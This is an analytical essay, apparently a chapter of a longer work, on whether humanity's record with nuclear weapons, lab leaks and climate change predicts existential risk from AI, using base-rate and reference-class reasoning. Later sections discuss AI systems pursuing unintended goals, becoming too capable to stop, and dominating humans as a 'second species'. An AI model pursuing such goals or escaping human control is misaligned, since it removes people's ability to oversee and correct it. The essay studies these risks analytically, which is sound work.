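Countries have continued to handle nuclear weapons carelessly since the Cold War. In 2007, an American bomber crew flew between two bases, apparently unaware that they were carrying six nuclear cruise missiles. In 2009, a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided in the Atlantic. In 2012, three protesters broke into an American nuclear facility. None of these incidents was likely to start a war, but they all involved rich, stable countries with decades of experience, which one would expect to be the most careful.

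### Biological weapons and laboratory leaks

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of misuse. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly expanded the work it banned. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

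The Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries no way to inspect Soviet laboratories. In 2020, Wiblin and colleagues noted that it had just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. They also describe how an earlier ban backfired. Japan began its own biological weapons programme, which went on to use plague against China, partly because its planners reasoned that weapons the Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good. Small groups have also tried to make biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working anthrax weapon before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

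Accidents have also happened in laboratories with peaceful aims. The virus that causes SARS escaped from a Beijing institute in 2004, and a pharmaceutical company accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated polio virus into a Belgian river in 2014. British scientists could study the foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, only under the strictest containment, but in 2007 it leaked from a badly maintained pipe at a research site and caused an outbreak. The operators repaired the pipe and the authorities renewed the laboratory's licence, but the virus leaked again two weeks later, which is more worrying because everyone involved had just been warned.

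No leak of this kind came close to ending civilisation, and most laboratories don't hold anything that could. But the leaks suggest that laboratories would sometimes lose control of a far worse pathogen too, unless they handled it much more carefully.

### Two kinds of slow harm

In 1992 governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments knew about the danger when they made the agreement, so ignorance can't explain the increase since then. Climate change now looks less likely to be existential than it once did, but the rise in emissions is still a clear example of people neglecting slow harm.

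In the same period, many of the same governments dealt well with another kind of pollution. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. They have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about the middle of this century.

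Chlorofluorocarbons were easier to phase out than fossil fuels mainly because replacing them cost less. A few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes, while fossil fuels powered most of the world's economy. How reliably humanity handles a dangerous technology therefore depends on how much people have to sacrifice and how many parties have to agree. The premise would be more accurate if it said that people handle dangerous technologies unreliably when safety requires giving up something they badly want.

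### What people have done well

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Avey (2023) recalls that many people at the time expected nuclear war to come quickly unless the world banned the bomb or put it under international control. Governments did neither, but even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare. Gavin (2020) notes in *How Dangerous?* that eight more countries have built the bomb since 1945 and that there have been innumerable crises, but he writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

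Leaders may have avoided nuclear war more out of fear than wisdom. Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy group, argues that nuclear war is unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible, and that a taboo against using the weapons has also developed. If so, the record shows that leaders can restrain themselves when they expect swift retaliation. This restraint is a form of reliability, but it protects less against false alarms and not at all against someone who doesn't mind dying or expects to remain anonymous.

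The superpowers also dismantled most of their weapons. By January 2026 the world had 12,187 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the 1980s peak, although between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads remain on high alert.

The agreements behind the cut are now breaking down. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. SIPRI expects the number of warheads to start rising, because countries are dismantling old ones more slowly and deploying new ones faster. In a brief conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani bases that SIPRI says probably have nuclear roles. Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation, so the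 episode could count as either a success or a failure.

Other successes show that people can work together, but they are weaker evidence of how people handle dangerous inventions. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980, had both American and Soviet support during the Cold War. Astronomers have found and tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide and put the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. In both cases, the danger was natural and almost nobody had an interest in preserving it. But smallpox was no longer only a natural danger once people could grow it. The Soviet Union made it into a weapon while helping to eradicate it, and the last person known to have died of the disease caught it in 1978 in a Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory.

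A call by scientists in 2024 to halt work on mirror bacteria is more relevant. These would be synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. The scientists feared that such bacteria could evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so spread widely and kill on an unprecedented scale. Some of them had been working towards mirror life themselves, and researchers rarely oppose their own project before it has harmed anyone. But nobody could yet make the bacteria, and abandoning them meant giving up little. The case doesn't show whether scientists would still hold back if mirror bacteria became easy to make or profitable.

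### Luck or safeguards?

A near miss can be evidence for or against humanity's reliability. Lewis, Williams and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On The Brink”—Really?*, denies that any of the incidents since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. On this reading, a second system that exposes a false alarm is a safeguard working as intended, and nuclear war has been avoided because of such safeguards and careful people.

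Choosing between these readings requires knowing what kept each incident from escalating and whether it would do so again. The 1979 alarm supports Tertrais, since checking the warning against a separate radar was a sensible precaution that others could repeat. Petrov's case is harder to classify. He relied on his own judgement, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. But his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to retaliate, so he wasn't the only barrier to war. And if armed forces deliberately choose calm people for such posts, their good judgement isn't simply luck.

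The other submarines near Cuba also weaken the case for luck. American forces pursued two of them until they surfaced, and neither captain used his nuclear torpedo, although Arkhipov was not there to calm them. According to the submarine commanders' draft report, one of the two, B-36, had escaped an American torpedo. If its captain really believed the Americans had fired on him, he showed restraint in worse circumstances than Savitsky's.

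Suppose each of the thirteen incidents on the Chatham House list had the same independent chance of ending in nuclear war. If that chance had been 50%, the world would have had only a 1 in 8,192 chance of avoiding war in all thirteen, so the risk per incident was almost certainly lower. If it had been 16%, the world would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of avoiding war. The record is therefore consistent with a fairly high risk per incident, but also with no risk at all, as Tertrais would expect.

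If each of the thirteen incidents had a 5% chance of leading to war, the world would have had about an even chance of getting through all of them. Lewis, Williams and colleagues could then be right that the danger was serious, and Tertrais could also be right that no single incident was likely to lead to war. The disagreement matters most for what to expect next, because the record of avoiding war should continue if it came from working safeguards but might not if it came from luck.

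### The yearly chance of a nuclear war

One can also set the near misses aside and use only the fact that there has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. Dividing zero wars by 81 years gives a rate of zero, which is obviously too confident. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century method for this kind of problem, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. It gives

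(0 + 1) / (81 + 2) = 1.2% a year.

The rule comes from assuming at the start that every possible yearly rate, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely, and then updating on the evidence. A starting assumption of this kind is called a prior. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates close to 0% or 100%. It adds a half to the events and one to the trials:

(0 + 0.5) / (81 + 1) = 0.6% a year.

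The two estimates differ by a factor of two although they use the same evidence. Since no nuclear war has happened, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Both priors also imply that someone in 1945 should have put the chance of a nuclear war in the first year at 50%. A prior that added only 0.1 to the events and one to the trials would now give about 0.12%. As with extinction, 81 years without the event rule out only the higher rates.

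The estimate also depends on whether the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as a nuclear war. If it does, and the record starts at the beginning of 1945, there has been one nuclear war in about 82 years. Laplace's rule then gives an annual probability of 2.4%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.8%. The argument for leaving 1945 out is that only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate in kind.

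Both methods treat the rate as constant, which it surely isn't. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* judges that nuclear use is probably less likely on an ordinary day now than during the Cold War, but that the risk is rising. Adding detail about past crises doesn't solve the problem, because there have been too few for firm statistics. Bennett counts twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

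Allowing for uncertainty about the true rate, Laplace's rule implies a 55% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years, and the Jeffreys prior implies a 33% chance. If either is roughly right, humanity's handling of nuclear weapons is too unreliable given the stakes, even though there has been no nuclear war since 1945. But someone who starts with a much lower prior can accept all the same evidence and still reject that conclusion.

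A nuclear war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. If one in a thousand nuclear wars led to extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume, these figures would imply an extinction risk of between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 3,000 over the century. That is only a few times Ord's estimate for all natural risk.

### Disasters that survivors cannot count

Survivorship bias affects the record of human-made risk as well as natural risk, because anyone alive to examine it will find no past human extinction. Writers on existential risk call this gap in the evidence the anthropic shadow, and they disagree about whether it should change estimates of the risk.

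Suppose someone in 1945 thinks human-made technology is equally likely to carry no risk of extinction or a 2% risk each year. In the dangerous case, humanity has a 19% chance of surviving 81 years. By the usual reasoning, survival until now makes the safe case about five times as likely as the dangerous one. Those who believe in a strong shadow reply that survival shouldn't change the odds, because in either case anyone able to ask the question would find that humanity had survived.

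Critics of this reply compare humanity's survival to that of a prisoner whose firing squad all missed. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose. Someone who set those odds in 1945 and is still alive has likewise learned something, since they might have died. The question is harder for people born later, because they would never have existed if humanity had died out early. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence is evidence for a safer world. If it is, the same reasoning also works for people born later.

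The dispute matters much less for nuclear war than for extinction. A war that killed five billion people would leave billions of survivors who knew it had happened, so the lack of nuclear war since 1945 is mostly genuine evidence, whichever view of the shadow is right. The argument that the shadow is small for natural risk depends on a very long record, so it doesn't work for an 81-year record of extinction risk.

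Secrecy also hides dangers that people survived. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost forty years. Lewis, Williams and colleagues say that little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and Bennett treats the list of known close calls as biased, incomplete and only a lower limit. But some entries on such lists may be exaggerated. One American airman claims that during a false alarm in 1962 an officer refused to abort a launch, and that two men were ordered to shoot him if he persisted. Historians should be cautious about this story, which depends on one person's memory, and about the details of B-59.

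### Whose record is it?

Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, who both study existential risk, have criticised accounts that treat humanity as a single agent. A few states and firms create most of the danger, and most people have had no say in it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Calling "humanity" reckless with nuclear weapons also blames the many countries that never built any.

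The objection is right about responsibility, and this changes the remedy. If the problem were a general lack of wisdom, we would have to wait for the whole species to mature, but laws, inspections and treaties can bind a few governments and companies. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because so few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals. The objection fits greenhouse gases less well, since a few companies extract much of the fuel but billions of people burn it.

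Everyone is still exposed to a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, though, whoever starts it. And if most people would prefer a safer arrangement but can't make a few powerful states accept one, that is a failure of coordination. The second premise is better worded as a claim that those who hold dangerous technologies have handled them too unreliably for the stakes, and that everyone else has only sometimes managed to restrain the holders.

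In this version of the argument, the risk depends on who holds a dangerous technology and how many holders there are. If nine independent owners each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, together they create a risk of about 0.9% a year. If one of them becomes careless and its own chance rises to 1%, the total doubles to about 1.8%, and that owner accounts for more than half of it.

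## Do earlier technologies tell us what AI will do to the risk?

The record of nuclear weapons, laboratory viruses and fossil fuels is evidence about AI only if AI resembles them in the ways that made them dangerous. People also invented the bicycle, anaesthetics and double-entry bookkeeping, and none of these endangered humanity. An estimate of how often new technologies raise existential risk therefore depends on the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. The choice of class largely determines the base rate, or how often the outcome has occurred in that class.

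### Three ways to classify AI

If the reference class is every technology, the base rate is close to zero. Out of many thousands of inventions, only a handful, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and engines that burn fossil fuels, have plausibly added to existential risk. There is some case for putting AI in this class, since most of its uses, from translation to spam filtering, are as harmless as most other inventions. Counting every technology also prevents forecasters from picking the cases that suit them. But most technologies could never have killed billions of people, however badly anyone used them, so their safety record is no evidence about the hydrogen bomb and may be no evidence about AI.

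Weapons of mass destruction have a much worse record. Nuclear and biological weapons probably both raised the risk. Chemical weapons probably didn't, because poison gas kills only the people it reaches. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, something can have a global impact only if it starts on a global scale or has a way to reach one, such as self-replication or coordination. Pathogens copy themselves, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. AI might meet this condition too, since its owners can copy a program across the world in minutes. But AI has many uses besides killing, and technologies are classed as weapons of mass destruction because they are dangerous. Putting AI in that class assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

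AI fits best among general-purpose technologies, which are used throughout the economy. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) gives the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. Apart from the carbon dioxide from burning coal, these raised existential risk mainly through what they made possible. Industrial economies built on steam and electricity could enrich uranium, and computers guide missiles and help biologists read and alter genes. Advanced AI would likewise be useful in nearly every kind of work, including weapons research. These precedents suggest that AI will raise the risk, but indirectly and perhaps slowly, since more than two centuries passed between the first practical steam engines and the atomic bomb. However, there are very few of them, and they hardly count as separate trials because electric motors and semiconductors grew out of the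 same industrial economy as steam power.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used several reference classes to estimate the probability that AI with superhuman abilities would cause human extinction by 2070.

| Reference class | Average estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.1% |
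| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 67% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The figure for threatening inventions also comes more from its starting assumption than from history. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, which also gave the estimate of 0.6% a year for nuclear war. With this prior, seven threatening inventions without an extinction give an estimate of 0.5/8, or about 6%, while eighty-one give about 0.6%. These are roughly the ends of his range for this class, so the result depends on how many past inventions one considers threatening.

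Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The highest estimates here depend on what humans did to other animals rather than on how humans have handled their tools.

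### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has no way to put a black ball back, but it hasn't drawn one yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck ("We have just been lucky") rather than to care or wisdom.

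Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. Governments can take some credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they were helped by how hard the materials are to make.

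Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, and countries have no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

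Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is well short of an existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would meet it, as would a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect humanity to recover.

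His black balls closely match the four ways of failing at reliable use. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, misuse would be almost certain. If a first strike could safely disarm an enemy, coordination would fail because each side would fear waiting. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, people could ruin it through billions of ordinary decisions. An accident could come from an experiment whose safety analysis contained a mistake. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

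A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a toy model for technological existential risk*, applies Laplace's rule of succession to the urn to estimate how much the harmless draws so far should reassure us. It defines a black ball as a technology that causes extinction. After *n* draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next *m* draws is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The estimate for the next century depends on what counts as a draw.

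| One draw | Past draws | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1770 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| A billion dollars of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The last two estimates are high because population and output have grown so much that, on these measures, most of the draws are still to come. But one reader of the post objected that Laplace's rule gives no probability to an urn without black balls. We could instead start with even odds that the urn has none, and keep the other assumptions. A run of 250 harmless draws would be certain if the urn had no black balls, but has only a 1 in 251 chance under Laplace's assumption. The run is therefore strong evidence that the urn has none, and the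 28% risk falls to about 0.1%. The 90% risk falls to about 1 in 4 million. Neither set of estimates is very reliable, because changing one starting assumption can change the answer this much.

Both calculations also treat all draws as alike. Bostrom points out that the urn must be long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others. The balls near the top could hardly have been black, since nobody could have killed billions of people with a plough or a loom, so drawing them safely was weak evidence about the balls further down. Only a few inventions, nearly all from the last century, have been powerful enough to be black, so the relevant track record is short.

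This is a good reason not to feel safe, but it isn't evidence that the next ball will be black. Bostrom's remark about luck also goes further than his argument allows, because humanity didn't need luck to avoid black balls if the urn contains none.

### From "large" to "dangerous"

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, describes an "argument from large impacts". Even if we know little about how advanced AI will develop, it will probably have very large effects, so it could be valuable to investigate how to direct them. This is a more careful version of the thought that AI is dangerous simply because it will change so much. Ngo's weak version says AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and his strong version says it will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet.

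AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) reconstructs the weak version in steps:

1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than they are to change humanity's long-term course.
3. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects on the future are more worth influencing.
4. AI currently looks possible to influence.
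5. So AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

This conclusion is about where to spend effort, not about danger. Someone certain that AI would be good for humanity could accept every step of the argument and try to make its effects even better. A shorter version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, does reach a conclusion about danger, but only by adding the premise that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

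The added premise is weak. AI Impacts notes that the world would be very different if people stopped producing electricity, yet nobody thinks electricity companies pose an existential risk for that reason. The size of an impact also depends on what counts as a single development. If all of AI counts as one, so might modern science, or another year of agriculture, without which most people would starve.

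Still, a change with small effects is less likely to cause a catastrophe, so the size of AI's effects is at least a reason to look more closely. To conclude that AI is dangerous, we also need a reason to think that many of its possible effects are bad. Humanity's record provides one, but only for effects that come from giving people more power to do harm. If AI's main effect were to cure diseases, its impact could be enormous, and the history of nuclear weapons would be mostly irrelevant to it.

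Ngo, crediting Ben Garfinkel, notes that people may have had no feasible way to influence the long-term effects of the industrial revolution. He guesses that AI will be easier to influence, because it will develop more quickly and power will be more concentrated during the transition. But if a few people steer a fast change, their mistakes will also matter more, and they will have less time to correct them.

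### Would the same argument condemn quantum computers?

If people can't handle power, any invention that gives them more of it looks dangerous. AI Impacts makes this objection to a related argument, that people who agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. That argument applies to anything that empowers humans, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous, and it would prove too much if it also condemned literacy and public health.

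In *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, Schiffer (2022) applies nearly the same reasoning to quantum computers, which provides a test of that reasoning. To describe a molecule exactly, an ordinary computer must track a set of quantities that grows exponentially with the molecule's size. A large quantum computer could simulate the molecule efficiently, so chemists could test many reactions and materials without a laboratory. This would speed up research and development across several industries.

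Following Ord, Schiffer believes that human-made risk is already too high for humanity to survive in the long term, and that people may need decades to learn to control technology responsibly. Large quantum computers have a realistic chance of arriving around mid-century, perhaps before people have learned to do this. He concludes that quantum computers would raise existential risk if they sped up technological progress in general and governance did not also improve.

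Schiffer also gives two more specific scenarios. Scientists who make viruses more dangerous to study them might do part of the work in simulation, and more scientists might do this research if it became easier. An AI system with harmful goals might use quantum computers for research that currently requires human laboratory workers. But the same simulations could help find vaccines, or catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and could replace some experiments on live viruses that might escape. Schiffer gives the risks more weight because humanity can't try again after an existential catastrophe. He calls for research on reducing the risks while people can still control the technology, but he would also try to allow responsible uses.

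This doesn't refute the argument, because its conclusion about quantum computers isn't absurd. Schiffer doesn't claim that the increase would be large, or that nobody should build the machines. Someone in 1750 who predicted that steam power would eventually raise existential risk would probably have been right, although industrialisation also made people far richer and longer-lived. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise warns against taking for granted that faster science is good for humanity on balance. It quotes von Neumann's view that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs".

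It is better to accept that the argument applies to many technologies than to invent exceptions for the ones we like, but this makes the argument less useful. If it leads to the same conclusion about quantum computers and cheaper electricity, it isn't enough by itself to show that AI deserves special concern. It is even uncertain whether a technology that mostly protects people would raise or lower the risk. To learn how much a technology will change the risk, we have to look at what it does.

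On that basis, AI is a stronger case than quantum computing. Schiffer's machines would speed up work that depends on simulating molecules and materials, but people would still have to choose the problems and decide what to do with the results. Advanced AI could do most of this intellectual work in every field, including the design of better quantum computers. It could also explain the results to people without the training to understand them, and it might act on the results without instructions.

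### Faster invention and wider access

Bostrom suggests imagining strings between some of the balls in the urn, so that pulling one out drags others with it. Advanced AI is a ball with unusually many strings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that people developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without AI, and that advanced AI could help them develop other technologies that threaten humanity. Ngo adds that AI with superhuman ability in science and engineering could invent very destructive weapons much faster than people can, perhaps before countries become better at coordinating.

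Steam engines and computers also sped up invention, so this difference is one of degree. It could still be very large if AI compressed into years the kind of progress that took two centuries after the steam engine. A faster pace may not in itself be more dangerous, partly because AI would also speed up protective inventions. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the dangers they guard against.

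AI Impacts offers two replies to this concern. Weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with AI, and developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 supports the second reply. However, only a few governments have had nuclear weapons, each with a country to lose, and AI might give many more people access to dangerous technologies.

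Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, nearly all of whom lack the means. The danger of giving them the means depends on how much harm each could do. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, he expects that civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. He estimates that persuading half the potential killers to change their minds might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the worst weapons would need only one willing user.

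AI could widen access by supplying expertise that such people lack. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make and spread the chemicals, however, and anyone building a nuclear bomb would still need several kilograms of plutonium. Schiffer, who is not a biologist, cites work on why engineering a pandemic is harder than non-biologists tend to suppose. Wider access to AI therefore matters more where the main obstacle is knowledge than where it is rare materials or practical skill.

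Developers could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. AI would then be more like nuclear weapons, with few owners and stronger controls, but those owners would have great power over everyone else. Ngo describes an extreme case in which a government uses automated surveillance and enforcement to make its rule almost impossible to end. A permanent dystopia of this kind would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody used a weapon of mass destruction.

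### Power that people may not hold

A nuclear weapon has no goals of its own, but an advanced AI system might act on goals that nobody meant to give it, and it might become too capable for people to stop. People would then no longer control how its power was used, so their record with earlier technologies would be of little help in predicting what it would do.

Ngo's strong version of the argument from large impacts is meant for this case, and AI Impacts treats it separately as the "second species argument". The argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a new "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. AI Impacts lists several objections. Humans may owe their position more to knowledge accumulated through culture than to individual intelligence. Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Powerful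 countries have often controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. These objections concern animals, empires and the nature of intelligence, so humanity's record with dangerous technologies can't settle them.

The risk from AI that acts by itself is the chance that people build and release a system they can't control, multiplied by the chance that the system, once released, causes an existential catastrophe. The record of earlier technologies, which includes laboratory accidents and failures of coordination between governments, is evidence about the first probability.

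Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first. A race to build superintelligent AI could leave a leading developer with a similar choice between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

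But suppose we learned from history that the chance of someone releasing an uncontrollable system was 50%. If such a system then had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.5%, and if it had a 50% chance, the total would be 25%. To choose between these figures, we would need a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, or evidence from the systems themselves. Because AI might act by itself, people's unreliability could lead to a catastrophe in another way, but most of the case for expecting one has to come from an argument other than humanity's record with technology.

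AI could also be safer than earlier technologies, because an AI system might reliably refuse to help anyone at all build a biological weapon. A gun works for anyone who pulls the trigger, and the coded locks on many American nuclear weapons only stop people who don't have the code. If AI systems do refuse reliably, some of their new power would come with a check on what people use it for, and a forecast based on earlier weapons could be too pessimistic.

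### Are people the real danger?

Some critics agree that people are unreliable but conclude that there is little need to worry about superintelligent AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view from comments in the media and call it the "argument from human frailty". By frailty they mean ordinary human limitations, such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, and the failings of organisations. According to the argument, AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with these frailties, so people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties, which they have good reasons to do anyway. The critics therefore see little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which AI takes over the world.

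Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can work on both problems, and may need to study the scenarios to find out which frailties matter most. They also doubt that every risk from AI requires frailty. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call that a collective frailty, but under a definition that broad, all harms from technology would be due to human frailty, and the claim would not help us prevent any of them.

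They also argue that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. This won't persuade critics who doubt the risk. Their other argument is that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. This argument is stronger because it applies whichever side is right.

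The frailty objection is even less of a threat to the argument from humanity's record, because the claim that the danger comes from people is already part of that argument. Careless drivers cause most car crashes, and giving them faster cars would still be dangerous. Likewise, if people stay as they are and AI gives them more power to do harm, the risk goes up, whether we blame the people or the AI. The critics are right that making people more reliable would reduce the danger, but to defeat the argument they would have to show that people can become more reliable about as quickly as AI makes them more powerful.

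## Does faster technological development bring more existential risk?

The fourth premise is that AI will make people much more powerful and that this will happen quickly. The level of technology is what people can do at a given time, and its speed is how fast that level rises. If people learn to make a deadly virus in 2040 instead of 2140, they gain the same dangerous knowledge, only sooner. If humanity will draw the same balls from Bostrom's urn either way, drawing them faster doesn't change their colours. We would need a further argument to show that drawing them faster is more dangerous, and some economists argue that it is safer.

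### Adding up the hazard

If δ(*t*) is the hazard rate at time *t*, the probability of surviving from now until time *T* is

S(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(*t*) d*t*).

This extends the formula for natural risk, exp(−*mt*), to a hazard that changes over time. The integral adds up the hazard over the period.

State risk adds to the total every year, so getting through a dangerous period in half the time halves the state risk from that period. Each new technology adds transition risk, whether the technologies arrive a year or a decade apart. Speed changes the amount added only if it changes how dangerous each step is, for example because people in a hurry test less or have no time to learn from the previous technology.

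Suppose ten dangerous technologies lie ahead, each with a probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives. Until the tenth arrives, humanity also faces a state risk of 0.1% a year, and after that the world is safe. If the ten technologies take *T* years to arrive, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ × 0.999ᵀ.

| Pace | Years | Risk per technology | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
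| Slow | 100 | 1% | 18% |
| Fast | 20 | 1% | 11% |
| Fast, with haste doubling the risk of each step | 20 | 2% | 20% |

Developing the technologies five times as fast cuts the total risk from 18% to 11% because it removes 80 years of exposure. But if haste doubles the risk of each technology, the fast path is slightly riskier than the slow one. The two paths are equally risky if haste raises the risk of each technology from 1% to about 1.8%. Across ten technologies, that increase adds about 8 percentage points to the accumulated hazard, as much as the 80 years would have added.

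Faster development can reduce existential risk by no more than the state risk it avoids. Even if all ten technologies arrived at once, the break-even would be only 2%, while the risk that haste could add has no such limit.

How much risk faster development avoids depends on how dangerous the present is. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage come to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. With that figure in place of 0.1%, the fast path would be safer only if moving faster raised the risk per technology from 1% to no more than about 1.02%. If existing dangers are unlikely to end civilisation, then getting past them sooner reduces the total risk very little.

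State risk could also come from AI systems already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), applies the same accounting to the months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. Slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A related paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% and state risk makes up half of the accumulated hazard. Taking twice as long would raise the chance to about 88% if nobody used the extra time to make AI safer. The 75% is an assumption, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

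The ten-technology example also depends on the world becoming safe after the tenth technology. If the state risk of 0.1% a year continued, the total risk over the century would be 18% at either speed. If each technology also permanently added 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk, as nuclear weapons added a lasting danger of war, the total would be about 25% on the slow path and 32% on the fast one, because people on the fast path would live with the new dangers for longer.

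### Could wealth make the world safer?

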